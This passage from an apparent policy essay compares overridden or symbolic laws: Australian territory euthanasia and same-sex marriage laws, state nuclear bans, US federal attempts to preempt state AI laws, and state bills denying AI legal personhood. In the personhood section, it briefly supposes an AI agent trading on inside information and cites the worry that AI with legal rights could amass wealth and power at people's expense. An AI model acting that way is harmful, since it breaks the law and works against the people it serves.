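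The override did not bind the states, however. They waited to legalize assisted dying because of opposition among politicians, not the public. More than 70 percent of Australians already supported it in polls in the 1990s, and 75 percent did in 2016. Research that Braun cites found that politicians argued against legalization far more often than for it in 1996, and that the two sides were close to even by the end of 2017. Members of conservative parties were more likely to vote no throughout this period.

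Victoria's bill passed partly because the government sponsored it, which no Australian government had done before. A parliamentary inquiry had taken 1,037 written submissions and held 17 days of hearings, and its members had visited countries where assisted dying was legal. Campaigners were also better organized by then. Andrew Denton, a well-known television presenter, founded Go Gentle Australia in 2016, and the group polled individual electorates to show members of parliament how their own voters felt.

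Passing assisted dying laws became easier after Victoria and Western Australia had done so. Tasmania, South Australia and New South Wales passed bills introduced by individual members, without inquiries like those in the first two states. In the speeches Braun quotes, supporters pointed to the two earlier states, and especially to the lack of evidence of coercion under Victoria's system. One Tasmanian member noted that Victoria's law had operated for a year without significant problems.

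The Northern Territory could not offer that kind of evidence, because four deaths in nine months were too few to show whether safeguards worked. If its act had lasted, other legislatures could have studied ten or fifteen years of local records, which might have advanced the cause a good deal. The override probably caused some delay in the states by ending the trial early. But the delay may have been small, because legislators in 1997 had little wish to follow the territory and could look at Oregon or the Netherlands instead.

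The delay is much clearer in the territories. The ACT passed a law in 2024, which took effect in November 2025, according to White, Haining and colleagues (2026) in *Voluntary assisted dying isn't available to all Australians*. The Northern Territory was the first jurisdiction to act but became the last. It held two inquiries after regaining the power to legislate on euthanasia, partly because more than 30 percent of its people are Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The Central Land Council, which represents Aboriginal people in the territory, had opposed the 1995 act as culturally inappropriate. The second inquiry used local interpreters and face-to-face meetings.

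The territory's assembly voted for a new voluntary assisted dying law on 27 August 2026. Every member supported it except one who abstained, according to White, Del Villar and colleagues, in *The Northern Territory has just voted to legalise voluntary assisted dying*. Patients will have access from early 2028, nearly 31 years after the override.

In *Voluntary Assisted Dying in the Northern Territory Revisited*, Okninski and Blake (2026) expected the long ban to lead to an unusually liberal law, because the second inquiry recommended no limit on life expectancy. The assembly chose a stricter law. Doctors must expect the patient to die within 12 months, and health workers may not raise assisted dying unless the patient does (Xinhua, *Australia's Northern Territory to legalize euthanasia for terminally ill patients*, 2026). The 1995 act had neither rule. Perron called the new law "a step backwards,"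 according to DWD NSW, a group that campaigns for assisted dying.

### Same-sex marriage in Canberra

In 2004 Parliament amended the national Marriage Act to define marriage as the union of a man and a woman. The ACT then tried to recognize same-sex couples by other means. Its assembly passed a civil unions law in 2006, but the national government had it annulled within weeks, using its power to disallow ACT laws. Parliament abolished that power in 2011, so the national government would now have to pass a statute or go to court to override an ACT law.

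The House of Representatives rejected same-sex marriage by 98 to 42 in 2012. Campaigners then turned to the states and territories instead, according to the Parliament of Australia's *High Court decides the ACT's same-sex marriage law is invalid*. The ACT assembly passed its Marriage Equality (Same Sex) Act on 22 October 2013. The national government sued the next day, according to the High Court of Australia's case record, *The Commonwealth of Australia v. The Australian Capital Territory*. Weddings began on 7 December, and about 30 couples had married by the time the court ruled on 12 December.

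Under the ACT's self-government statute, a territory law has no effect to the extent that it is inconsistent with national law, but it counts as consistent if the two can operate side by side. The ACT drafted its marriage law with that test in mind. The national marriage law covered only marriages between a man and a woman, and the ACT's covered only same-sex couples. The ACT law also dissolved a couple's marriage automatically if either partner later married under national law. The territory argued that the two laws dealt with different kinds of marriage.

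In *The Commonwealth v Australian Capital Territory* (2013), six justices of the High Court of Australia unanimously rejected this argument. They first considered whether Parliament itself could legalize same-sex marriage. Both governments agreed that it could, but the justices decided the question themselves. If Parliament had lacked that power, the ACT's act would probably have survived, because it would have created a type of union that Parliament could not create.

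Opponents of the power argued that "marriage" in the constitution kept its legal meaning from 1901, when the colonies united. The justices replied that marriage law had never been fixed. The old English definition was of a union for life, yet Parliament in London had introduced judicial divorce in 1857, and Australian law had since recognized polygamous marriages for many purposes. They concluded that "marriage" in the constitution also includes same-sex marriage.

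The justices then interpreted the national Marriage Act, especially after its 2004 amendments, as a complete statement of who could marry. That ruled out any other kind of marriage in Australia, so the ACT could not add one. The territory's entire law was therefore void, and it had to pay the national government's legal costs.

The justices said they could decide this case without considering Parliament's special power over territories. They also noted an earlier judicial statement that the test for territory laws is more forgiving than the section 109 test for state laws. A state's same-sex marriage law would therefore almost certainly have failed too, and campaigners who had been seeking such laws in New South Wales and Tasmania had to return to the national Parliament.

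### Whether the marriage act helped the national campaign

The ruling helped campaigners by confirming that Parliament could legalize same-sex marriage, so opponents could no longer hope to have a national law struck down for lack of power. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commonwealth v Australian Capital Territory [2013] HCA 55* (2013) drew the same conclusion at the time. But the benefit was modest, because both governments had accepted before the hearing that Parliament had this power. Without the ACT's law, Parliament could still have legislated and defended its own law in court afterward.

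The governing Liberal and National parties were divided over same-sex marriage and in 2015 promised a national vote. The Senate refused to authorize a compulsory vote, so in 2017 the government held a voluntary postal survey instead. About 80 percent of eligible voters returned the form, and 61.6 percent of those voting supported same-sex marriage. Parliament legalized it on 7 December 2017, exactly four years after the first same-sex weddings in Canberra.

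Those weddings may have made same-sex marriage more familiar to Australians, as supporters sometimes say, but Australians also had many examples abroad. New Zealand had begun same-sex weddings a few months before the ACT, and Ireland and the United States legalized them in 2015. The divided government had more to do with the timing. The ACT's 74 percent vote in favor, the highest in the country, doesn't show that the weddings increased support, because existing local support probably explains both the assembly's act and the later vote.

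The ACT's declaration mostly harmed the couples who married under it. Their marriages were void from the start, and those who still wanted legal recognition in Australia had to marry again under the 2017 law. Some may have knowingly accepted this risk, since the lawsuit had begun weeks before anyone could marry. Terminally ill ACT residents had less choice in the euthanasia case, because they lost any prospect of a local law through a vote in another territory's assembly.

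### State bans on nuclear power

Australia has a research reactor near Sydney but has never had a nuclear power plant. Victoria banned reactors in 1983, and New South Wales banned both reactors and uranium mining in 1986. Both states had abundant coal, and no company was planning a reactor in either. Queensland passed its ban in 2007, when Prime Minister John Howard was promoting nuclear power. That law also requires the state to hold a statewide vote if the national government moves to build a reactor there.

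The bans had almost no drawbacks for decades. They also added little legal protection after the federal Parliament passed its own prohibitions on nuclear power plants in 1998 and 1999, because anyone who wanted to build a reactor in Victoria would have needed to change national law first.

In June 2024, Peter Dutton, the leader of the national opposition, proposed seven government-owned nuclear plants on the sites of coal-fired power stations. Five of the sites were in New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland. Dutton could have repealed the national prohibitions if he had won the election and had the votes in the Senate, but those states' own bans would have remained.

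Dutton argued that national law would override the state bans, and he was probably right. Parliament could use its power over corporations or other listed subjects to authorize the plants, and section 109 would displace the bans. It could also take the land, including state-owned land, if it paid fair compensation. Unlike American states, Australian states did not need an economic reason for their bans, but the bans would still have given way to a valid national law that conflicted with them.

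Legal power would not have been enough to build the plants quickly, however, because the states control much of the planning, water and transmission that a power station needs, and all three premiers opposed the proposal. Queensland changed government in October 2024, but the new premier, David Crisafulli, also refused to lift the ban, even though he and Dutton belonged to the same party. Leaving a ban in place is easier than repealing it, because repeal requires a politician to publicly support reactors.

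Dutton lost the May 2025 election, so neither Parliament nor the courts had to decide whether the state bans could stand. The bans probably did not determine the result, since the governing Labor Party attacked his nuclear power plan mainly over its cost.

The bans had made Dutton's nuclear plan harder to carry out at a time that suited their supporters, long after the legislators of 1983 and 1986 had left office. A symbolic ban on an industry that doesn't yet exist can have little practical effect for forty years, then obstruct a later government that wants the industry. The Northern Territory's euthanasia law and the ACT's same-sex marriage law had practical effects much sooner, because patients and couples used them as soon as they could.

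## The federal effort to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have tried since May 2025 to stop all fifty states from regulating much of AI, a broader effort than the Australian Parliament's override of two small territories on a single subject. Congress had not passed a law to do this by early December 2026, so state AI laws remained enforceable except where a court had blocked them. But the campaign had already changed which laws some states were willing to pass.

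### Two failed attempts in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI for ten years. Supporters chose the budget bill because it could pass the Senate through reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. But each clause in a reconciliation bill must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state regulation has no obvious effect on either.

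The House attached its ban to a plan to spend half a billion dollars on AI for the Commerce Department. In IT Brew's *How House Republicans are trying to modernize the Commerce Department* (2025), Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that it made no sense to buy AI for federal agencies if they had to follow 50 different state approaches. This argument was weak because states generally cannot regulate what federal agencies do. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, replied that the department could modernize without a ban, and objected that the clause "preempts with nothing."

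In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas turned the ban into a funding condition. A state would have to pause its AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The condition gave the clause an effect on the budget and made it formally voluntary for states.

*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes the other changes. Supporters renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause," exempted laws that apply generally instead of singling out AI, and cut its length to five years. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated further exemptions for child safety and for laws like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people against imitations of their voices. Blackburn soon decided these exemptions were too weak and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat,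 in moving to delete the moratorium entirely.

The Senate deleted the pause on state AI laws early on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since senators who liked the pause had little reason to defend it once it was lost. Still, the opposition was broad, and 17 Republican governors had written to congressional leaders against the idea.

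In November 2025, supporters tried to add a similar clause to the annual defense bill and failed again. Bullock argued that any later version would probably have to include real federal rules because, outside reconciliation, it would need at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate.

### What Executive Order 14365 told agencies to do

The president then acted without Congress. A draft of his executive order leaked on 19 November, and he signed the final version on 11 December. It gave several federal agencies tasks, most of them due within 90 days.

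| Agency | Task | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to sue over state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March | Not published by 22 June |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states with laws on the list | 11 March | No terms by 30 September |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones | 90 days after the list | Still waiting for the list in June |
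| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deception displaces state AI laws | 11 March | Proposed a statement on 1 July |
| White House advisers | Recommend a federal preemption law | No date | Four-page framework in March |

LawAI, the legal research institute where Bullock works, notes that the task force may base its lawsuits on the dormant commerce clause, existing federal regulations, or any other ground the department can find. Its first success came in Colorado, where it joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had already filed against the state's AI Act. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argued in an article for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that the department would find it harder to win cases it brought on its own. Each suit also deals with only one law and can take years.

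The Commerce Department's list was supposed to guide much of the rest of the federal effort. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) required the department to consult the president's AI adviser and other White House officials, identify state laws that conflict with federal policy, and refer some of them to the task force. According to Baker Botts, a law firm, the list was to focus on laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that require disclosures that may violate the First Amendment. The list would not itself void any law, which takes a court or Congress, according to ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025).

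Sources disagree about whether the Commerce Department has published the list. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gives a publication date of 11 March and names Colorado's and California's laws among those on the list. But Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the department had not publicly announced any list, and Jung wrote on 22 June that it still had not published one. The wiki's date is probably the deadline for publishing the list.

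The department's announcements fit that reading for the broadband terms, which were due on the same day. On 6 March NTIA (2026), the Commerce agency that manages the broadband program, announced that it had received 188 written comments and heard from 175 speakers about the money. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that the agency was therefore delaying its guidance, including its guidance on which states might be ineligible.

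### The broadband money

The order could threaten so much money because the broadband program had spent less than Congress expected. The administration had pushed states toward the cheapest technology instead of fiber, and about $21 billion of the $42.45 billion budget was left. States hoped to spend some of it on things other than new connections, such as devices and digital training, and the order targeted these "non-deployment" funds. Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported that the leaked draft made states with listed laws ineligible "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

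That limit may be tight. In a letter reported by ArcaMax, members of Congress argued that the 2021 law gives the agency no power to restrict how states use the leftover money within the law's broad terms, and called any attempt to withhold the money over AI laws "blatantly unlawful." The argument resembles the one that defeated the Transportation Department's immigration conditions in Rhode Island.

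No court has ruled on the AI condition because the department has not yet imposed it. On 3 September NTIA announced that some of the money would go to homes and businesses that earlier bidding had missed, and that guidance on other uses would come later. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) gives a timetable of up to 97 days to settle the list of locations, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal review, or about nine months in total. The agency wants to know the cost of this round before deciding what else states may do with the money.

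The delay affects every state, including those with no AI laws. According to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026), Republican senators from Nebraska, Kansas and Maine had pressed NTIA in March to hold another round of bidding. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that, as of 30 September, states were still waiting for an answer on the remaining money. Carrying out the threat would therefore annoy some Republican senators, but states can't easily challenge a condition the administration hasn't set yet.

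### Pressure on state legislators

The unissued condition still influenced legislators in Republican states in spring 2026. In Tennessee, state senator Ken Yager sponsored SB 2171, which set rules for frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, and for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. On 24 March, Yager promoted the bill to a Senate committee as a way to protect children. Two weeks later, he supported an amendment that removed the frontier-model rules but kept the chatbot rules. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* attributes the change to White House intervention.

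A broad Missouri bill on liability for harm caused by AI met objections that the state could lose $900 million in federal money for rural broadband. No federal rule at the time made Missouri ineligible for the money, but legislators had good reason to be cautious about risking it for an untested bill. MultiState also reports that frontier-model bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or lost provisions after federal pressure.

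The White House gained more from these contacts than from its formal program. Axios described the calls to state legislators as a "whack-a-mole approach" because officials dealt with bills one at a time as they appeared. The calls took little effort and produced no order that a state could challenge in court. They probably worked best where legislators belonged to the president's party and needed its support. Democratic legislators in California have less reason to take such calls seriously.

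Federal influence is hard to separate from other causes, since most state bills fail anyway and technology companies were lobbying against many of the same ones. Tennessee is the strongest case for federal influence because the sponsor himself gave up half of his bill within two weeks.

### The trade commission's statement

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The executive order told the agency to explain when a state law that requires changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with that ban. The FTC responded on 1 July, almost four months late.

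Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the theory. AI companies lead customers to expect a system that tries to give accurate answers and pursue the user's own goals. A company that secretly steers the system toward another goal, such as an ideological one, may be deceiving them. Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception. Under this theory, Section 5 overrides a state law that forces a company to deceive its customers, because the two conflict.

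Suppose a state holds the maker of a hiring tool liable when the tool disadvantages applicants of one race, and the maker adjusts the tool's rankings to reduce that risk. On the FTC's theory, the maker may have deceived employers who expected unadjusted rankings. But the maker can obey both laws by telling employers about the adjustment. The FTC accepts that disclosure can cure the problem, but not through a notice "buried in terms of service."

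That answer undermines the case for preemption, because a company that can comply with both laws cannot claim that doing so is impossible. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) argues that the agency then has only obstacle preemption, the looser test that Justice Thomas rejects. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty advised a Democratic FTC chair and is not a neutral source, but the legal point is sound. Arnold & Porter gives the agency's best reply, which is that laws like Colorado's make hidden adjustments more likely because companies may find some adjustments hard to explain to users.

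The statement's main example was Colorado, whose legislature had already repealed the ban on "algorithmic discrimination" that prompted the order. The FTC argued that the replacement law raises similar concerns because it may still leave AI companies liable when a customer uses their product to discriminate. Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that the FTC did not answer when a reporter asked whether any state or city law currently violated federal law.

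Noah Kenney, a consultant who commented on the proposal, told Stateline that its real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption." The comment period ran only to 31 July, and a policy statement is not a binding rule. In that respect the statement resembles the symbolic state laws it opposes. It may even increase regulation of AI companies, because a later commission could use the same theory against a chatbot that secretly favors advertisers.

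### Minnesota's ban on undressing tools

In the spring of 2026 Minnesota passed HF 1606, a ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to turn a photo of a real person into a realistic nude image. The law applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software that lets users do this, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. A company can be liable even if it did not know about the image or intend it, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

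xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban violates the First Amendment, and pointed out that its own policies already forbid users to make such images without consent. That might suggest a law that merely repeats what firms do. But a company that breaks its own policy owes nobody a fine, whereas HF 1606 would penalize it each time a user got past its filters.

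The Justice Department filed a statement in the case on 18 August supporting xAI's challenge. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should block the law immediately. The main federal statute on the subject, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not ban the tools that make them.

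Going further than federal law is not normally a reason to strike down a state law, unless Congress set a ceiling. The department was in effect asking for a ceiling that Congress had not set.

This filing is consistent with the executive order, whose exemption for child safety applies only to the proposed federal law and doesn't limit the task force's lawsuits. Lawyers and state legislators had widely understood the order to exempt child safety in general. Under the order, the federal law should not preempt lawful state rules on child safety, data-center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. HF 1606 also protects adults, so even a broader exemption might not have covered it.

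On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after it passed to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests strongly favored the state. The state could therefore start fining companies while the case continued, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

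xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. A temporary block does not settle whether the law is constitutional. If xAI eventually wins on free speech grounds, the result will not be preemption at all, and a similar federal ban would face the same objection.

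### Which laws the campaign attacked and which it spared

Federal officials mainly targeted state laws and bills that set rules for how companies build or adjust general AI systems, including Colorado's rules on discrimination and the frontier-model bills in Tennessee and other states. They also targeted Missouri's liability bill because it could have made companies pay for a wide range of harms.

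Federal override efforts mostly spared rules on companion chatbots and children, and MultiState found that state legislators were turning to chatbot bills as a safer option. The federal efforts also left New York's data-center pause alone.

Minnesota's HF 1606 doesn't fit this division, since hardly anyone defends undressing people in photos without consent. xAI had already sued over both it and Colorado's AI Act, so the Justice Department could join cases that xAI had prepared. Having no company willing to sue may protect a law more than popularity does.

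### The arguments over a single standard

The best argument for one national standard is that a company trains a general AI model once and then offers it everywhere. If a single large state regulates how the company trains or adjusts the model, the company may have to follow that rule even for customers in other states, who had no vote on it. Food companies faced the same problem with Vermont's labels. Bullock, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that frontier development is largely interstate commerce and that the federal government should ideally regulate it. He also accepts that early regulation of a new technology can lock in bad rules.

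Supporters add that the burden is growing. S&P Global cites a count of 145 AI-related state laws passed in 2025, over 50 percent more than in 2024. Large companies can pay lawyers to follow them all, but small ones have to spread the same cost over fewer sales. According to Fortune (2026), President Trump argues that scattered state rules are too risky while the United States competes with China for the lead in AI.

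Opponents of federal override reply that supporters should count the laws that regulate AI companies, not every AI bill. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a paper for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Many set budgets, governed public agencies or dealt with faked images of real people. Only 33 of them, or 12 percent, placed specific duties on the companies that develop or deploy AI, and those came from 12 states. The White House had cited about 1,200 bills, but most bills fail. By the count Hayden used, states enacted only 136 of 1,136 bills in 2025, and only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies.

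Hayden's count is good evidence against the claim that each of the fifty states is taking a different approach. It is weaker evidence against the argument about training, because one California law can affect a developer more than a hundred budget items. The count also ends in 2025 and leaves out Minnesota's ban. A firm operating in all 12 states would still have to follow 33 laws, although Hayden argues that they share similar aims.

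Bullock objects to the timing of preemption. Congress and the states divided authority over railroads, electricity and airlines gradually, as problems appeared. Towns regulated electric power first, then states, and Congress took over interstate wholesale sales only in 1935, after courts had struck down state attempts to control them. Even the 1978 airline law, which supporters of preemption often cite, displaced only state rules on "rates, routes, or services" and left states free to deal with matters such as airport zoning and lost luggage. Bullock would let Congress preempt state laws only where it replaces them with its own rules, or where it has decided that a specific, well-understood area needs no rules.

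### The preemption clauses before Congress

By 2026 the main proposals in Congress offered federal rules in return for preemption, as Bullock had predicted. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still apply general laws to AI and regulate how people and companies use it.

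In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized," though the bill does not distinguish federalizing state laws from preempting them. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal version.

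Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft bill turns a floor into "a federal ceiling." That is accurate for laws on model development, but the draft would not affect most of the state laws in Hayden's study. Its time limit would also force Congress to revisit the subject or let the states regulate again.

Blackburn's own draft, released in March, would displace state laws that conflict with it. Hayden notes that states could still pass stronger protections for children and consumers, so the draft would partly serve as a federal minimum. Jung suggests that a Senate bill by Cantwell and Todd Young could displace state laws without mentioning them, by putting a federal center in charge of developing voluntary best practices. That seems unlikely, because courts find field preemption where federal regulation is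 thorough, and voluntary practices would not regulate anyone.

In September, Senators Cruz, John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a stronger bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their bill would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but nobody outside the talks could say how many because the senators had not published a text.

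House plans in November would keep stricter state laws in force, making the federal rules a floor. Democrats and state officials would find that easier to accept, but companies would lose most of what they wanted from preemption, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. A company might accept such a law for other reasons, such as public trust, but the law would no longer be defensive preemption.

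Congress has little time left to pass any of these proposals after the midterm elections on 3 November. Like the daylight time bill, they will lapse in early January if they have not passed, and supporters would have to start again with a newly elected House. Until then, supporters' best chance is to attach a clause to a bill that Congress must pass, the tactic that failed in 2025. Neither party will have 60 seats in the new Senate, so a bill outside reconciliation will still need votes from both. On election day, voters also sided against data centers in nearly every local measure, which may make members of either party more reluctant to free AI companies from state rules.

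## State declarations that AI is not a person

Federal officials have shown almost no interest in the most symbolic state laws on AI, those that deny it legal personhood. When Idaho passed the first one in 2022, no state was close to letting a computer program own property or sue, and no American court had treated AI as a person. Saudi Arabia had announced in 2017 that a robot called Sophia was a citizen, but Liebman thinks that was probably a publicity stunt.

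Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills declaring that AI is not a person, and four states have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

| Measure | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 720 (2022) | Bars personhood for AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects | Law; House 50–17, Senate 30–5 |
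| North Dakota HB 1361 (2023) | Defines "person" for the state code | Law |
| Utah HB 249 (2024) | Bars courts, agencies and legislators from granting or recognizing personhood for AI and ten other categories | Law; House 58–11, Senate 19–6 |
| Tennessee SB 837 (2026) | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from "person" in the state code | Law; Senate 26–6, House 93–2 |
| Oklahoma HB 3546 (2026) | Would bar legal personhood for AI | Passed the House 94–2, died in the Senate |
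| Ohio HB 469 (2025) | Would bar personhood, declare AI nonsentient and make developers responsible for harm | Three committee hearings in 2025, no floor vote |

Tennessee's bill became law on 28 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. Oklahoma's bill passed a Senate committee in April, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported, but went no further. Ohio's bill will lapse at the end of December if it has not passed.

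North Dakota's law is weaker than it appears in most tallies of such laws. Its first draft would have denied personhood to AI, animals, the environment, corporations and governments. Legislators replaced the ban with a general definition, which Liebman treats as a guide to reading other statutes rather than a prohibition. Tennessee's law is also a definition. Utah's is the strongest as written because its terms apply to the legislature itself, but a later legislature could repeal it.

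### From rivers to chatbots

AI was a minor concern in the first of these laws, Idaho's. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told senators that the agriculture industry had raised the issue because it feared that farm animals would gain legal rights. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals," which would include people, and contained no protection for corporations. A corrected version followed within a week.

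Utah's law was mainly a response to the "rights of nature" movement, which seeks legal standing for rivers, lakes and forests. The law's sponsor, Walt Brooks, laughed when a constituent suggested the bill, but then read about environmentalists using personhood in court. Several Utahns testified against it because they wanted legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. The law denies legal personhood to eleven categories, including AI, bodies of water, land, plants, weather, "atmospheric gases" and astronomical objects.

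Florida had already responded to the same movement differently. After residents of Orange County tried to win legal rights for two rivers, a 2020 state law barred local governments from granting such rights to any part of nature. Texas had similarly taken the decision on fracking away from its towns after Denton's vote.

In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, state representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill against what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda." The bill also denied personhood to AI and the weather, because it used Utah's list of things that cannot be legal persons. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Tony Rost's article in *The Regulatory Review*, found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all copied Utah's list and definitions.

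A second group of bills, beginning in 2025, dealt only with AI. The Missouri House's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would have barred the state from treating AI systems as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings." Ohio's HB 469 uses the same words, and AI Frontiers found them in a Wisconsin bill too.

This is better evidence of copying than anything in the history of the fracking bans, but it shows only where legislators got their wording. They probably became interested because of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and later chatbots.

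Republicans voted 162 to 5 for the Idaho and Utah laws, and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. But the AI-only bills drew support from both parties. The 94–2 vote in Oklahoma's House and the 93–2 vote in Tennessee's required the votes of most Democrats in each chamber. In September 2026, Kentucky Democrat Adrielle Camuel announced a similar bill (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

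### What the sponsors wanted

Sponsors most often say they want to keep companies responsible for what their products do. Cody Maynard, who wrote Oklahoma's bill, told SAN that if AI is not a person, "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI" (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's, made a similar argument in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026), saying, "It is the human responsible before the court."

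The worry is reasonable because corporate personhood usually protects shareholders from a company's debts, and a software "person" could protect its maker in the same way. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, opposes AI personhood because an injured person might be able to sue only a program with no money.

But denying personhood does not make anyone else liable. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to invest its money legally, and the agent trades on inside information. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Kaste that there is "a hole in the law" here, because the company may not have intended the crime and nobody can prosecute the agent. A California law addresses part of the problem by stopping defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Ohio's bill would go further and be much more than symbolic, because it would make developers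 responsible for "any direct or indirect harm" their systems cause.

Many sponsors also give religious reasons, which do not depend on a chatbot's abilities. Maynard's announcement, the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026), appeals to rights "endowed by our Creator" and argues that machines made by people should never have the same status as people. Nichols told Kalantry that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator, not from algorithms. Claggett relies on the doctrine of *imago Dei*, that only humans bear God's image, and has argued that a talking donkey would still not be human.

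Kalantry objects that the same legislatures recognize corporations as persons, although no corporation is human or bears God's image. Idaho and Utah wrote exceptions to preserve corporate personhood. A sponsor could defend corporate personhood as a convenient legal tool for the people behind the corporation, but that would mean personhood need not depend on being human. The question would then be whether AI personhood would also be useful.

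Some scholars think AI might be a legal person. AI Frontiers cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts. In their view, a system with its own goals would then have something to lose, and so a reason to obey the law. The article also gives the main objection, that AI systems could use these rights to gain wealth and power at people's expense.

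Sponsors also mention child safety. The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) links SB 837 to deaths involving AI companions, and Maynard filed his personhood bill alongside one that would have kept such companions away from minors. This is the weakest of the reasons because, as *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out, a child can become just as attached to a chatbot that the law does not recognize as a person.

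### Declaring that AI is not conscious

Critics object most strongly to the bills that declare AI nonsentient. A legislature can decide who may sue or own land, but its vote does not determine whether a machine is conscious. Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 25 to 30 percent for the chance that any AI would have inner experiences within ten years. Rost accepts that this chance is too low to justify special protections now, but thinks it is too high to justify permanently declaring AI nonsentient.

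None of the four enacted laws mentions consciousness. The clauses that critics find hardest to defend are in bills that have not passed, such as those in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin. Legislatures often use legal fictions, so a court might read "nonsentient" as an awkward way of denying rights. But Claggett told reporters that AI will "forever and always be non-sentient," so at least one sponsor means it as a statement of fact.

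Rost also objects that none of these laws or bills has a review date. He suggests a ten-year limit, or a review whenever a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Britain created a standing committee on animal sentience to advise ministers as evidence develops.

Rost overstates the problem when he writes that the laws close the question "permanently," because any later legislature can repeal them by an ordinary vote. But legislatures seldom return to old declarations. Washington State's 1980 ban on imported radioactive waste is still in its code, decades after the courts struck it down. Vermont's fracking ban at least specified when later legislators should repeal it. Sponsors would give up very little by adding a review date, since they could keep the ban on personhood in the meantime.

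### The Dickey Amendment comparison

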